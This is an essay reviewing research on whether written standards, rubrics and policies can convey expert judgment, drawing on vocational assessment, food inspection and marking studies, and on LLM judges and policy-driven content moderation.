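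### Counting interactions

The essay *Why the Most Valuable Things You Know Are Things You Cannot Say* counts the combinations of a pedestrian's fifty variables. It also holds that the important information is in how these variables interact, with a wet road, for example, mattering differently depending on the car's speed. The research on formulas casts doubt on whether anyone would need to write all these interactions down.

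Goldberg's psychologists had eleven scores for each patient and were free to use any combination of them, including 55 pairs and 165 triples. Many clinicians at the time believed that reading such patterns was central to their skill. A weighted sum of the scores, which ignores these patterns, was slightly more accurate than the psychologists, so any patterns they used gave them no overall advantage over it.

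The essay's own example shows why adding can work so well. Doubling a car's speed roughly quadruples its braking distance, and a wet road roughly doubles it. If a slow car needs 4 metres to brake on a dry road and 8 on a wet one, a car going twice as fast needs 16 and 32. The interaction is strong, since rain adds 4 metres for the slow car and 16 for the fast one. Yet a formula that starts with 1 metre, adds 18 if the car is fast, and adds 10 if the road is wet gives 1, 11, 19 and 29 metres, which puts the four cases in the right order and accounts for 92% of the variation between them. A pedestrian who needs the exact distances can use an equally short rule that starts with 4 metres, multiplies by four if the car is fast, and multiplies by two if the road is wet.

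Adding up considerations fails badly when one reverses the effect of another, as when a list of suggestions helps one bereaved user and hurts another, so whoever writes the criteria has to state such reversals. If a judgment depended on thousands of them, the essay's claim that no usable text could convey it would be correct. But the number of possible pairs of considerations is the same whether there are three reversals or thousands, so counting pairs can't show whether a usable text could convey the judgment.

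The essay's better argument is that novices do not even perceive the features that experts use. Its example is a car that drifts slightly within its lane because the driver is not paying attention. The essay claims that nobody can point out such a feature in words to someone who does not already perceive it. Yet most readers will understand the example at once and could look out for drifting cars on their next walk, though noticing them reliably would take practice. The chick-sexing sheet is a more careful test of the claim. It used two lobes that novices could already see to direct them to a bump they had overlooked.

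### Criteria that change during grading

The experts discussed so far each had a criterion before anyone tried to find out what it was. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that people sometimes form or change their criteria while judging.

They had built EvalGen, a tool for developers who want to check a language model's output automatically. A model suggests criteria in plain language, and the developer can edit or delete them or add her own. A model then writes several checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a language model to grade the output. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best agrees with her marks.

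Shankar and colleagues asked nine professionals who had built products with language models to evaluate a model's outputs for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them. Seven participants began with criteria and two began by grading. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered and changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

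Some participants added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Another twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. For the hashtag "#Nike", one participant did not want the model to pick out Nike at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which looked for the symbol, and it matched only the second participant's grades.

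Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. This is a strong claim to base on nine people who spent less than an hour on a task that was mostly not their own. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep raising new questions. They may be right, but they did not follow anyone for long enough to find out.

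The two kinds of drift also have different implications. A participant who adds a criterion after seeing a new fault may have held it all along without thinking of it. If one output in fifty has a particular fault, someone who reads 20 outputs has about a 33% chance of seeing it, and someone who reads 100 has an 87% chance. New criteria would therefore keep appearing for some time even if the grader's standard never changed. Researchers could test this by describing the fault to graders before they see an example and asking whether they consider it a fault. If they say yes, they already held the criterion and the first rubric was incomplete.

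Relaxing "all" to "most" looks more like a real change of mind. It may be an improvement if the original rule was too strict. But the participants may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do, and a developer might not want a rubric relaxed for that reason.

In both cases, participants could usually say what they had changed afterward. Criteria drift therefore gives reason to expect that a rubric written before any grading will need revision, which is a much weaker claim than that no rubric can state the criteria. Some participants drew a practical lesson themselves, with one saying that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

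### Preferences made while choosing

Psychologists had found something similar in consumers and gamblers long before language models. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but then set a higher price on the riskier one. The size of the prize counted for more when they set prices than when they chose. If people had simply looked up a fixed preference, they would have ranked the bets the same way both times. Many psychologists concluded that people partly construct their preferences when asked.

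Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, teaches Nisbett and Wilson's work alongside another such finding, which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003. They had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and say whether they would pay it for each of several goods, such as wine or a computer keyboard. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Those with numbers in the upper half offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a cheaper computer accessory. Ariely and his colleagues called this combination of arbitrary amounts and a sensible order "coherent arbitrariness".

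The experiments with homes and films limit how far one can take this. A single set of weights described people's choices well, and people reported those weights accurately, which they could not have done if they made up their preferences afresh for every choice. People may often construct a cut-off or a price on the spot, while the direction of their preferences is more stable.

If grading works the same way, a developer can settle some of a rubric before seeing any output. She probably already knows that more proper nouns are better than fewer, and that a reply should not lecture a bereaved user. She may not know how many exceptions to tolerate, or how much advice makes a reply a lecture, and it would be sensible to decide that after reading some replies. But the first replies could then influence her as the social security numbers influenced the students. After ten terrible replies, she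 may accept a mediocre one that she would have rejected after ten good ones. If several people are grading, they should therefore start with the same mixed batch, and recheck their earliest grades once they have settled on a cut-off. The developer should also decide early whether graders will score replies one at a time or compare them in pairs because, judging by the bets, the two methods can give different winners.

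## What happened when institutions wrote their standards down in more detail?

Codification means putting a standard into explicit text that others will apply without its author's help. Governments and universities were doing this long before AI developers were. When the people applying a standard disagreed, these institutions usually described it in more detail.

If people still disagree after a standard is written down in more detail, the text may have failed to convey what its writers agreed on, or they may never have agreed. One way to find out is to have experienced people judge the same cases without the text. If they agree with one another, and newcomers who have only the text do not, the text has left something out. If the experienced people disagree too, they have no shared standard for better wording to capture, although somebody could still choose one for them.

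### Competent or not yet competent

Britain introduced National Vocational Qualifications (NVQs) in the late 1980s to certify that people could do a job such as laying bricks or serving in a shop. An assessor watched a candidate at work, asked questions, read through a portfolio of evidence and decided whether the candidate was "competent" or "not yet competent". Candidates did different tasks in different workplaces, so the written standard was meant to keep these decisions comparable. Supporters believed that sufficiently specific criteria would guarantee this.

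The education researcher Alison Wolf argued in her 1995 book *Competence Based Assessment* that adding detail to standards still left them open to interpretation. Officials wrote performance criteria for each part of a job. When these proved open to different readings, they added range statements, which listed the circumstances a candidate had to cope with, and then lists of required knowledge and acceptable evidence. Wolf saw no natural end to this spiral of specification, because assessors had to interpret each addition as well.

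A retail unit on giving customers information and advice required the assessor to have observed the candidate on three occasions. Greatorex and Shannon (2003), in *How can NVQ assessors’ judgements be standardised?*, found that assessors at two colleges interpreted even this plain wording in a variety of ways. It leaves unclear, for example, whether three customers in one afternoon count as three occasions or one. One assessor wanted the organisations that award the qualifications to specify "exactly what sort of evidence they want", which would have continued the spiral towards more detailed standards. The researchers had a similar problem with their own form. It offered "insufficient evidence" as a third verdict, and some assessors wanted to tick it together with one of the others. Greatorex and Shannon realised that they should have defined whether this meant insufficient evidence to decide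 or insufficient evidence to pass.

Assessors still disagreed when the standards were more detailed. In a 1995 study, three to seven assessors judged each of 35 units from candidates' portfolios, and for 16 of the units at least one assessor said "competent" and another "not yet competent". The disagreement would be less worrying if most of the candidates were near the borderline, but nobody knows how widely their abilities varied.

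The assessors may not have been applying the text. By one estimate, following the rules strictly would have required over a thousand separate judgments for a single qualification. Wolf found that assessors instead formed an opinion of the candidate as a whole. Their disagreements are therefore good evidence that people won't apply every criterion literally, but we can't learn much from them about what would happen if people did.

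The assessors also showed little sign of sharing a standard beyond the written criteria. Nearly all of the ten assessors at the two colleges believed they and their colleagues interpreted the criteria the same way, but only one had ever taken part in an exercise comparing assessors' verdicts on the same evidence. Wolf thought that consistency came from close networks of assessors who discuss candidates' work. *Two heads are better than one* (Greatorex, 2002) describes a Scottish example Wolf relied on, in which assessors of a communication course could not interpret the criteria, formed a network to discuss them, and became more consistent.

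Discussion does not always help. Greatorex and Shannon had the ten assessors judge eight portfolios, spend a session comparing verdicts with one another and with officials, and then judge eight more of similar quality. Before the session, 86% of their verdicts matched the most common verdict on the portfolio, but afterwards only 70% did. Part of the drop came from assessors using "insufficient evidence" more often, but agreement still fell from 93% to 88% if both ways of refusing a pass are counted as one verdict. With so few assessors, the fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement. The assessors still rated the exercises as useful for standardising their decisions.

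Officials continued to favor this kind of specification despite the evidence against it. *Realizing standards of practice in VET* notes that in 2016, two decades after Wolf's book, a government panel was still warning against standards based on a narrow analysis of job roles.

### Agreeing on the wording

Around 2000, Britain's Quality Assurance Agency asked panels of academics to set out what graduates in each subject should achieve. Rust, Price and O'Donovan (2003) recall in *Improving students’ learning by developing their understanding of assessment criteria and processes* that the results were cautiously titled "benchmarking statements". The panel chairs said they had struggled to find language that conveyed a level of achievement.

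The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in 2014 that no amount of consultation would have solved this. He distinguishes a criterion, which is a quality that markers look for, from a standard, which is a fixed level of achievement. A panel that agrees graduates should show "strong" analysis has agreed on a criterion but not a standard, because each member may have a different level in mind.

Sadler gives two reasons why more detail would not help. First, the qualities in a rubric overlap. Explaining "integration" as how well the parts of an essay fit together brings in its focus and the order of its ideas, which the rubric already lists separately. Second, the meaning of words for amounts, such as "moderate", "thorough" and "excellent", depends on the work the marker is reading. She judges an essay outstanding by comparing it with others, usually the ones she has just read. Any longer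 explanation of "thorough" will contain more words of this type.

Rust and colleagues report that the business school at Oxford Brookes University wanted common standards across its courses, so it drew up a grid of 35 criteria and described the performance each grade required on each one. But different tutors used exactly the same descriptions for a first-year course and for a master's degree in business, apparently without difficulty.

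The tutors seem to have had a standard that the text left out. They presumably expected more of master's students, and did so deliberately. The school could have added "for a master's student", but that would help only readers who already know what such students can do.

A department can make its wording less open to interpretation by counting things. If "thorough" means citing at least twelve sources, markers will agree about who has met the requirement, but a student could meet it with twelve irrelevant sources. De Vos and Belluigi, in *Formative assessment as mediation*, give the example of a student asked to write a haiku, who may get the syllables right without producing anything poetic. They recommend describing the kind of thinking the work should show instead of setting exact specifications, which again leaves the assessor to decide what level the work has reached.

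Sadler concludes that codified academic standards cannot, even in principle, do their job, which is more than his argument supports. He shows that a text cannot fix a level of quality for readers who have nothing else in common. But tutors who marked the same fifty essays last year may understand "strong" in much the same way, and a rubric that uses the word will then work well for them. The Brookes grid did help markers to be more consistent, mostly when they had discussed it before using it. Sadler's own remedy also relies on words. He would keep a collection of marked student work, each piece with its grade and a written explanation for it, so that "strong" refers to something the reader can look at.

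### Ninety minutes of marking

Brookes students also found the grid of limited use by itself, so Rust and colleagues tried teaching them to apply it. They ran the study in a first-year business course with about 300 students and repeated it with the next year's intake. All the students received the written criteria and two sample assignments, one excellent and one a borderline pass, and were supposed to mark both at home. About half then came to a voluntary 90-minute workshop, where they compared their marks in small groups, heard a tutor explain each criterion, marked the samples again, and saw the tutor's marks and comments. Three weeks later, all the students handed in their own coursework. The markers did not know who had attended the workshop.

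| Average mark (%) | Attended | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| First intake, another course before the workshop | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| First intake, coursework after the workshop | 59.8 | 54.1 |
| First intake, a similar course a year later | 57.9 | 51.3 |
| Second intake, another course before the workshop | 58.7 | 55.8 |
| Second intake, coursework after the workshop | 59.9 | 52.9 |

Rust and colleagues conclude that written criteria are not enough and that students need to practise and discuss the marking. The results are encouraging, but the students chose whether to attend, and those willing to spend an extra 90 minutes on an assignment may also have worked harder on it. The study compares students' earlier marks to rule this out, but in the second intake the students who later attended were already almost 3 points ahead on those marks. Subtracting the earlier gaps leaves attendees with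 an advantage of about 5 points in the first intake and 4 in the second. Earlier marks were compared for only 193 of the 294 students in the first intake and 135 of the 321 in the second.

The comparison is also narrower than people sometimes suggest. Students who did not attend also had the sample assignments, and probably saw the tutor's annotated copies, which circulated widely. The study therefore tests the effect of marking and talking together, not of adding examples to a bare list of criteria.

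The marks students gave at home fit Sadler's distinction well. Of the 116 students who handed in their marking sheets, nearly all ranked the two samples correctly. But only 29% gave the excellent sample the A that tutors had given it, and 54% gave it a C. With only the text and samples, students could tell better from worse but did not know where the grade boundaries lay. After the discussion, 8 of the 39 small groups moved closer to the tutors' grades, which they had not yet seen, and none moved further away.

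The workshop did not make attendees better at judging their own work, which suggests that it did not convey the standard itself. In the second intake, 39% of attendees predicted their own grade correctly, compared with 45% of those who had not attended. Attendees were less likely to overrate their work by two grades or more, but twice as likely to underrate it. They seem to have learned what good work looks like and become harder on themselves, without learning exactly where the tutors set the grade boundaries.

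### Two inspectors in one kitchen

The law professor Daniel Ho ran a better-controlled study with food-safety inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. American health codes are long (the federal model code runs to nearly 800 pages), but they still leave inspectors discretion. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) gives the example of the phrase "adequate spacing" between foods.

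Ho and the county randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. Both saw the same kitchen, recorded violations separately and then compared notes. In 60% of the visits they cited different major violations. On one visit, two inspectors watched staff make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation.

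The 60% figure can mislead because it counts visits with any difference. If a form had 25 major items and two inspectors agreed on each of them 96% of the time, they would still differ on at least one item in about 64% of visits. But most items are obviously fine in most kitchens, so it is easy for inspectors to agree on those.

Inspectors sometimes issued different citations because they disagreed about how dangerous something was, but Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that citations differed even when inspectors agreed about the risks. For example, some inspectors preferred to give a restaurant a spoken warning. These inspectors may fully understand the code but have a different view of when to enforce it.

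The inspectors in the peer review group also met every week to discuss the items that caused the most disagreement. Ho compared over 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out on their own. Peer review increased the number of violations recorded by 17% to 19%. Ho explains that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the group became more consistent, although considerable variation remained.

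This is good evidence that the programme worked, because participants were chosen at random. It does not separate the effect of the shared visits from that of the meetings or the new written guidance. The county used the disagreements to find out which items needed clearer standards, and then wrote those standards. Its officials knew exactly which phrases had divided two people standing in the same kitchen, whereas the people who added text to the NVQ criteria mostly had to guess which phrases would cause disagreement.

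Before the programme, then, the inspectors shared a code but had no common standard for parts of it. Talking to one another passed on standards that some of them already had and, in cases like the salad dressing, probably helped to create one. Much of the variation may still have nothing to do with understanding. When the county later began to display ratings at restaurants, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although independent observers found no appreciable change in how the restaurants handled food. The inspectors still knew what the code meant, but a citation now had more public consequences for the restaurant.

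Adding rules can even reduce consistency. John and Valerie Braithwaite found in the 1990s that Australian nursing-home inspectors, who worked with 31 broad standards, rated homes more reliably than American inspectors, who had over a thousand regulations to enforce. Ho quotes a study that found the American inspectors could not cope, so that some standards "are completely forgotten". Inspectors at the American nuclear regulator also vary widely in how many violations they detect, and a section chief there said that "people can write requirements forever".

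### Building a laser from the papers

In 1970, a Canadian laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, and others tried to build their own. The standard for a copy was clear to everyone because it either produced a beam or did not, whereas people could argue about what counts as strong analysis or adequate spacing. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how the knowledge needed to build the laser spread among British laboratories.

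Collins found that nobody had built a working laser using only written sources. Every successful builder had learned something essential through personal contact, and nobody succeeded when their only help came from someone who had not built a working laser.

This was partly because the laboratories were competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering what the visitors had not thought to ask. In other cases the builders did not know what mattered. For instance, one electrical lead had to be short, and people who copied a working laser closely could get this right without realising its importance. Once somebody understood the requirement, they could state it in a sentence.

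The study therefore shows that the papers left out something essential, but it leaves open whether another document could have included it. A research paper also has a different purpose from a construction manual. The field was small and most people in it knew one another, so few laboratories can have tried for long with the papers alone.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a later case in which the gap lasted about 20 years. Russian physicists had measured sapphire's quality factor, a measure of how slowly its vibrations die away, but nobody in the West managed to repeat the measurement until 1999. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western laboratories.

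However, recognising a working laser was the easy part, so Collins's finding is not direct evidence that a criterion for judging would be as hard to pass on.

### Where checklists worked

Written lists have also had successes, most famously in surgery. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist has staff confirm aloud, for example, that they have the right patient and have counted the sponges. In 2009 Alex Haynes, the surgeon Atul Gawande and their colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. But when David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted surgical checklists, they found no significant fall in deaths.

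The surgical checklist reminds a team of things that everyone already accepts and anyone in the room can verify, such as that they should operate on the right patient. It prevents people from forgetting a standard, which is a different problem from not sharing one. Hospitals also tend to introduce checklists together with training and new ways of working, so the list may not account for all of the improvement.

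In 2005 King County revised its health code and put roughly half of the violations on a checklist, while inspectors still had to recall the rest from memory. Ho, Sam Sherman and Phil Wyman studied 15 violations whose wording had not changed and for which inspectors received no new training. According to a Cato Institute research brief, they compared the same inspectors visiting the same restaurants before and after the change, using 95,087 inspections, and found that the checklist had no appreciable effect. Making a violation more prominent did affect how often inspectors cited it, even though the violation itself stayed the same.

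One would expect this if inspectors mainly disagreed about what counts as a violation and when to cite it. An inspector who thinks raw egg in a dressing is acceptable will still think so after the item gets a checkbox.

Rubrics can help with judgments of quality too. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that they can make marking more reliable, especially if they are specific to the task and come with examples or training for markers. A rubric for one essay question can name the argument a good answer should contain. The chick-sexing sheet was similarly narrow, covering only one decision, whereas the Brookes grid had to cover every assignment in a business school.

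Sadler's example of a fully successful written standard is the one for safety glasses in Australia and New Zealand, which runs to 109 pages. To test for medium impact resistance, a technician fires a steel ball 6 millimetres across at the lens at 45 metres per second. The glasses fail if the lens cracks through, if more than 5 milligrams of material come off the back, if the ball passes through, or if anything touches the eye of the dummy head. Two laboratories that follow the procedure should get the same result without speaking to each other.

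Sadler thinks this standard differs in kind from an academic one. Its readers also need training, since they must know how to measure velocity and operate the equipment, but technicians everywhere learn these things the same way. Unlike people who mark essays, its writers could choose a number, such as 5 milligrams, and make it correct by agreeing on it, as long as glasses that passed the test protected people's eyes well enough. The 109 pages don't cover whether medium impact resistance is enough for a particular workshop, so whoever runs the workshop has to decide.

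## Do more detailed rubrics and policies make AI judges agree with people?

Written standards might work better for LLM judges, which are large language models that grade or compare outputs, than they did for people, because a language model can work through a thousand separate judgments where a human assessor falls back on an overall impression. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on who writes its rubric. It used 1,147 pairs of replies to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters, with a record of which reply people preferred. Seven models judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric each model wrote itself from the request, and with a human-written rubric.

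| Judge (% correct) | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Average of all seven | 50.4 | 56.2 | 82.6 |

Judges scored about 26 percentage points higher on average with human rubrics than with their own, and every model scored at least 22 points higher. Without a rubric, judges did no better on these pairs than guessing, which would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the pairs to be hard, and in many the worse reply looked better, for example because it was at least one and a half times as long or sounded more confident.

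The human rubrics were short, mostly four to six yes-or-no questions. Two annotators drafted each one from the request without seeing the replies, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts. The annotators included requirements the user hadn't stated. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric checked whether the reply noticed the missing rate, avoided guessing it and requested it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a reply that assumed 3% to one that requested the rate. Another user wanted code to convert any database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the reply to say that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries that nobody had mentioned.

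Competent people apply criteria like these without stating them, but the annotators put each one into a sentence. This is good evidence that at least some tacit criteria can be conveyed in words. It also counts against the strongest conclusion Shankar and colleagues drew from criteria drift, because these annotators wrote their criteria before reading the replies the criteria would be used to sort.

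Extra length did not help by itself, but more criteria helped when they were the right ones. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 of its own rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two of the human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

Even with human rubrics, the judges got about one pair in six wrong. Some of these mistakes came from misusing the rubric. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one reply lacked it, then chose that reply anyway because it explained the problem better.

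### Writing criteria and choosing them

A model may write a poor rubric because it fails to generate the right criteria, or because it generates them but fails to identify them as important. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, separated these two failures in legal due diligence, where lawyers check a company's documents before a deal. Senior practitioners had written 58 to 73 criteria for each task. A model searched the same documents in ways such as reading clause by clause or following a name from one document to another, and proposed 336 to 478 criteria per task. These covered 88% of the experts' criteria, but when an automatic ranking picked the top 60, the selection covered only 35%. A ranking with access to the experts' rubric found 60 that covered the full 88%, so most of the experts' criteria that the automatic ranking missed were already in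 the pool.

The automatic ranking was crude because it favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool. A better ranking method might narrow the gap, although asking a language model to prune the list made the result worse. The study also had only four test tasks, and it used the same model to write the criteria and to match them with the experts'.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, used people's judgments to choose the criteria. They showed a model pairs of replies, told it which one people had preferred, and asked what criterion would tell the two apart. This produced a bank of about a thousand criteria in plain language. A small neural network then learned which criteria were relevant to which requests, and the system learned how much each criterion should count. It went back to the pairs that it still got wrong, or only just got right, and added criteria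 for those. Given a new request, it selects six criteria and adds up their results:

*lead of reply A over reply B = sum of (relevance × weight × result)*

The result for a criterion is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B.

On Zhang and colleagues' pairs, a judge using these criteria was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% using the human rubrics and 59.0% using rubrics it wrote unaided. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, had also written the criteria in the bank, so it could evidently put most of what it needed into words. It lacked information about which criteria people care about, and roughly 35,000 judged pairs supplied that.

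Part of what the system learned was how much weight to give each criterion, which was not expressed in words. When Sun and colleagues kept the six selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell by 18.5 points, to 64.3%. The human rubrics seemed to work without weights, probably because each was written for a single request. A specific criterion such as whether a reply asks for the missing interest rate nearly decides the case, while a general one such as "sticks to the requested content" has to be balanced against others.

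The near-tie with the human rubrics is less impressive than it looks, because some of the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the tests, but the system could still have learned the tastes of the people who judged both. The two kinds of rubric also led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of these cases. For example, a student asked for help polishing a personal statement. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric gave credit for a revised statement, which was what the student wanted.

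Rubrics also help much less when the choice is easier. On three benchmarks of more ordinary comparisons, the judge averaged 87.0% without a rubric, 87.2% with the learned criteria, and 78.5% with its own rubrics, so a poor rubric can make the model misjudge a comparison it would have got right without one.

Rubrics written by people also aren't necessarily good. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three sources of rubrics for questions that need long, researched answers. Existing human-written rubrics won 28% of their head-to-head matches, rubrics a model wrote from general knowledge won 40%, and the study's own rubrics won 70%. Zhang and colleagues' annotators may have done well because they had a careful procedure and a reviewer.

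For school exams, an institution has already chosen the criteria. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the official New South Wales syllabus, descriptions of each grade band, and a glossary of the verbs used in exam questions. Under the glossary, for instance, an answer to an "explain" question must link causes with effects. The model wrote a rubric for each question and used it to mark students' answers. In a preliminary evaluation, its marks were comparable to those of human tutors. Matching human tutors is a modest target, because markers with detailed rubrics often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier marks.

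### Two weightings, two winners

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly may have no basis for choosing a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Reply A mentions walking and the bus, and compares them. Reply B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria, and each reply passes two.

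| Criterion | Reply that passes | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Winner | | A, by 0.70 to 0.30 | B, by 0.70 to 0.30 |

Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, which does not mention weights. To state the general condition, let *xₖ* be how much better A does than B on criterion *k*, and let *wₖ* be the weight of that criterion, with all the weights adding up to 1. A's lead is then

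*L(w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*.

The rubric makes A the winner only if *L(w)* is above zero for every weighting the rubric allows, and B the winner only if *L(w)* is below zero for all of them. In the campus example, *L(w)* ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

If a rubric allows any positive weights, reply A beats reply B whatever the weights only when A is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Adding criteria can break a tie, but it can't settle a conflict, where each reply is better on some criterion, because each will still be behind on the same criterion as before. A new criterion can also create a conflict where there used to be a clear winner. If each criterion is equally likely to favour either reply, independently of the others, two criteria will favour the same reply half the time, but five will all do so only one time in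 sixteen.

Real criteria agree more often than that. In the HUMAINE dataset, people judged AI outputs on four criteria and also named an overall winner. In 78% of its 30,425 later comparisons, no weights were needed to find a winner. Pan and colleagues then required every weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4, so that a reply that wins on three criteria beats a reply that wins on the fourth. This settled another 2.5% of the comparisons. The new verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the verdicts that needed no weights. A developer can therefore settle some conflicts by stating roughly how much each criterion matters, but those verdicts have a somewhat higher risk of error.

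Pan and colleagues also tested whether judges notice when the criteria don't determine a winner. They gave six models the results on five pass-or-fail criteria and a rule to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted, which explicitly banned weights and majority votes. None of these models reasoned step by step before answering. All six were right every time the criteria did not conflict, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed when the replies swapped places. The 577 choices that stayed the same all went to the reply that had won on more criteria, as they would have under a majority vote.

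Models that reasoned first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot supply a weighting that the developer left out. When GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI reasoning model, read actual replies without any rule for conflicts, it chose a winner in 44% of 400 conflicts. In 30% of the 400, it chose one without stating its assumptions. When told to withhold a verdict, it always did.

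A judge can sometimes reasonably fill in weights that the rubric leaves out. A person choosing between the two campus replies would do the same, and a model may have learned enough about people's priorities to choose as most people would. But a developer who reads only the rubric cannot tell which priorities the judge used, and another judge may use different ones.

### When people share the criteria

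Weights are often not the main source of disagreement. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compared each pair of replies for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also said which they preferred overall. Pan and colleagues used each person's three comparisons to pick a winner, leaving out cases where the comparisons conflicted. The winner differed from the person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. They then kept the rule and the person's overall preference, but replaced the person's comparisons with the average of the other three people's. Disagreement rose to 780 cases, or 28.8%. It rose by a similar amount when they used just one other person's comparisons, so averaging did not cause the increase.

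The 0.6% probably makes the rule look better than it is, because the same person gave both the comparisons and the overall preference and may have adjusted one to fit the other, but the contrast is still large. These people had the same three criteria and combined them in much the same way when the criteria did not conflict, but they disagreed about which reply was more helpful or more truthful. A judge that reproduced one person's verdicts perfectly would often contradict another's, and no wording of the rubric could make it agree with both.

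Models and people can differ in the same way. On 23 MultiPref pairs, all four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. Four reasoning models judged these pairs in both orders, with instructions to withhold a verdict if the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still chose a winner in 16 of its 45 valid answers, and another model did so in 25 of 29. No model broke the rule by its own scores. When a model chose a winner, it had scored the replies differently from the people, and its scores showed no conflict.

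More specific criteria would probably reduce such disagreement. "Does the reply ask for the interest rate?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is the reply helpful?" But if some people think a helpful reply should assume a rate, a developer who writes the first question into the rubric is siding against them. The judges will then agree with her and the people who share her view.

### Policies written for a machine

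*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how online platforms are changing the way they moderate users' posts. Traditionally, experts wrote a policy, people used it to label thousands of posts, and engineers trained a classifier on the labelled posts but not on the policy itself. Now a platform can put the policy in a language model's prompt and change the rules by editing the text.

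This removes the labelled posts used to train the classifier. The people who labelled them also tested the policy on odd cases and asked what it meant, and with thousands of labels, occasional misreadings mattered little. When a model reads the policy directly, the text has to convey everything its writers intended. Palla and colleagues add that small changes in format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can affect the verdicts. A platform still needs some human judgments to check whether the model applies the policy as intended.

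Early attempts led to long documents. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had worked on moderation at OpenAI and Facebook, recommended in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024) that policies define every important term and spell out what each category excludes as well as what it includes. Without a list of the groups that a hate-speech policy protects, models sometimes ignored gender or extended protection to hobbyists. They admitted that the resulting policies were onerous to write and hard for people to read. Their own example illustrates the problem, since its list of what counts as "hate crime text" ends with an item that does not count. British officials had a similar difficulty when they kept adding detail to vocational standards.

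Models have also struggled to follow rules that differ from the usual ones. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 models, mostly from 2025, apply four sets of rules to the same 2,000 texts. The rules for a shopping site banned all insults, while those for an esports chat banned insults about gender but allowed most others. GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time when it flagged a violation under the shopping rules, but only 51% under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training overrides rules that permit offensive language.

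That is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. A permissive policy leaves fewer violations to find, which lowers this score even if the model applies both policies equally well. Suppose a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of permitted posts. If half of all posts break the rules, 82% of its flags will be correct, but if only a fifth do, that falls to 53%.

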